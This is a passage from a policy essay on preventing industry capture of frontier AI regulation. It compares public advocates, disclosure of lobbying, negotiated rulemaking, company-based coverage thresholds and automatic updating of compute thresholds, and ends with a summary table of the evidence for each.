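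Advocates can acquire interests of their own. California makes insurers pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to cases about insurance prices, and insurers complain that most of the money goes to Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the law. For AI, a levy on developers would be safer than donations from them, because Bertrand and colleagues found that some nonprofits echo their donors. The advocate would also need clearance to read the evidence that companies redact. The assessors now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI see some of that material, but they have no duty to argue the public's case and no power to sue.

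### Publishing meetings and drafts

Since 1993 an executive order has required the White House budget office to disclose its meetings with outsiders about draft rules, and has required agencies to identify the changes made during the office's review. Haeder and Yackee could study lobbying there only because these records existed. But industry still dominated the meetings, and the disclosure requirements cover only the last stage of rulemaking, long after the early contacts that Wagner described at EPA.

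Even less is on record about AI legislation. Outsiders can't tell who asked for the revenue test in SB 53, because legislators don't have to publish the amendments that lobbyists send them. Requiring them to do so would take little effort and would provide the evidence of industry action that Carpenter and Moss's standard calls for. It might also change what companies ask for. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft federal bill soon after Politico published it, though that is only one case. Companies that expect publicity may also make their requests by phone rather than in writing.

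### Negotiating the rule

An American agency can also invite companies, public interest groups and other affected parties to negotiate a proposed rule among themselves. Congress encouraged this in 1990, hoping for faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Cary Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997) found that EPA's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years, compared with about three for its other rules. Opponents sued over half of the 12 negotiated rules, compared with about 26 percent of EPA's significant rules overall.

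Twelve rules make a small sample, and Philip Harter, a leading advocate of the method, disputed how Coglianese had counted both time and lawsuits. But agencies choose negotiation when they expect agreement, so the negotiated rules should have had an advantage. Later surveys did find that participants were more satisfied with negotiated rules than with ordinary ones.

A process can satisfy its participants and still be captured. Consensus gives every participant a veto, including the firm that the boundary would bring under regulation, and small groups can seldom spend months in meetings. Negotiation might help settle the format of an incident report, but it is a bad way to choose a capability threshold, because each developer could hold out for a threshold just above its own next model. The EU's Code of Practice avoided this by having independent experts write the text, although developers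 had better access to them than anyone else did.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Lawmakers can also limit disputes over technical definitions by regulating companies instead of defining models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering companies that spend heavily on AI research. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research toward highly capable general-purpose AI in the past year, or plans to in the current one. They expect only five to ten American firms to be at the frontier.

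They list the disputes that a compute threshold can cause. Officials must decide whether training compute includes the compute used to generate training data, whether a restarted run counts twice, and what to do about a model that continues to learn after release. Each answer gives a company another way to stay below the threshold. They give OpenAI's o1-mini as an example of a capable model that the threshold would almost certainly miss. It is a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding.

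A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for those abilities. Basing coverage on a company's spending avoids this, because the company is covered before it tests anything. The law can then also address dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of a training method or sabotage by an employee.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The Nvidia deal suggests another gap. A developer could buy research through licences instead of doing its own, so the definition would have to count that spending. Companies could also argue about which projects count as covered research. An auditor can verify the total budget much more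 easily than how it is divided between covered research and other work.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this. A spending test is therefore a sound basis for duties that suit large organisations, such as disclosure and security, but it can't be the only boundary. They suggest that a law could also cover any company that has trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. That would bring back some of the arguments over counting, but only for companies below the spending threshold. Unlike most thresholds in this field, the approach places its burden on incumbents and is hard to use against a new rival.

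### Who may move the line

A threshold fixed in a statute becomes outdated. California took 19 months to get from introducing SB 1047 to signing SB 53. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it fell by about four-fifths in that time. The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to update the definition. That office could act faster, but it would hear mostly from the companies it was defining, as the workplace committee did.

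An agency can also misuse the power to move a line, or leave the line where the industry wants it, as the CFTC did with swap dealers. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, but the Parliament or the member governments can veto the change within a few months. The veto is a reasonable protection against abuse, but it doesn't help if the Commission does nothing.

A legislature could reduce both dangers by making the safer outcome the default. A statute could lower the compute threshold every year by a formula based on measured gains in efficiency, and let the agency stop a reduction only if it published its reasons and the legislature voted to approve. The law would then stay up to date if the agency did nothing, whereas the FCC's inaction in 2006 gave Verizon its exemption. The number of ordinary models covered would grow quickly, so a company-based test would have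 to exempt small developers. Any power to name an individual company or model would still need stated criteria and a quick court hearing. A look-back review could check how the agency had used that power and its power to stop reductions.

| Process | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Stale numbers and repeated lobbying over them | Strong that firms still cluster below the line; no good index yet for compute |
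| Rebuttable presumption with a power to designate | A regulator that must prove every case | Moderate: courts have mostly upheld it, but only since 2024 |
| Designation case by case | Fixed numbers that miss dangerous firms | Weak: MetLife won in court and no designation survived |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for experts | Companies that judge their own evidence | Strong for the problem, weak for the effect of the rules |
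| Mixed panels with expiring exemptions | Exemptions that outlast the need for them | Moderate: two contrasting histories with several possible causes |
| Funded public advocates | Officials who hear only from industry | Weak to moderate: case studies |
| Disclosure of meetings and drafts | Influence that leaves no record | Strong for detecting influence, weak for preventing it |
| Negotiated rulemaking | Slow rules and lawsuits | Mostly negative, from 12 rules; no test of its effect on capture |
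| Regulating by company | Disputes over technical definitions, and burdens on small rivals | Long use in banking; little for AI |
| Automatic tightening unless legislators object | Stale statutes and inactive agencies | Untested for AI; the swap-dealer case shows that an agency must not be able to cancel it |
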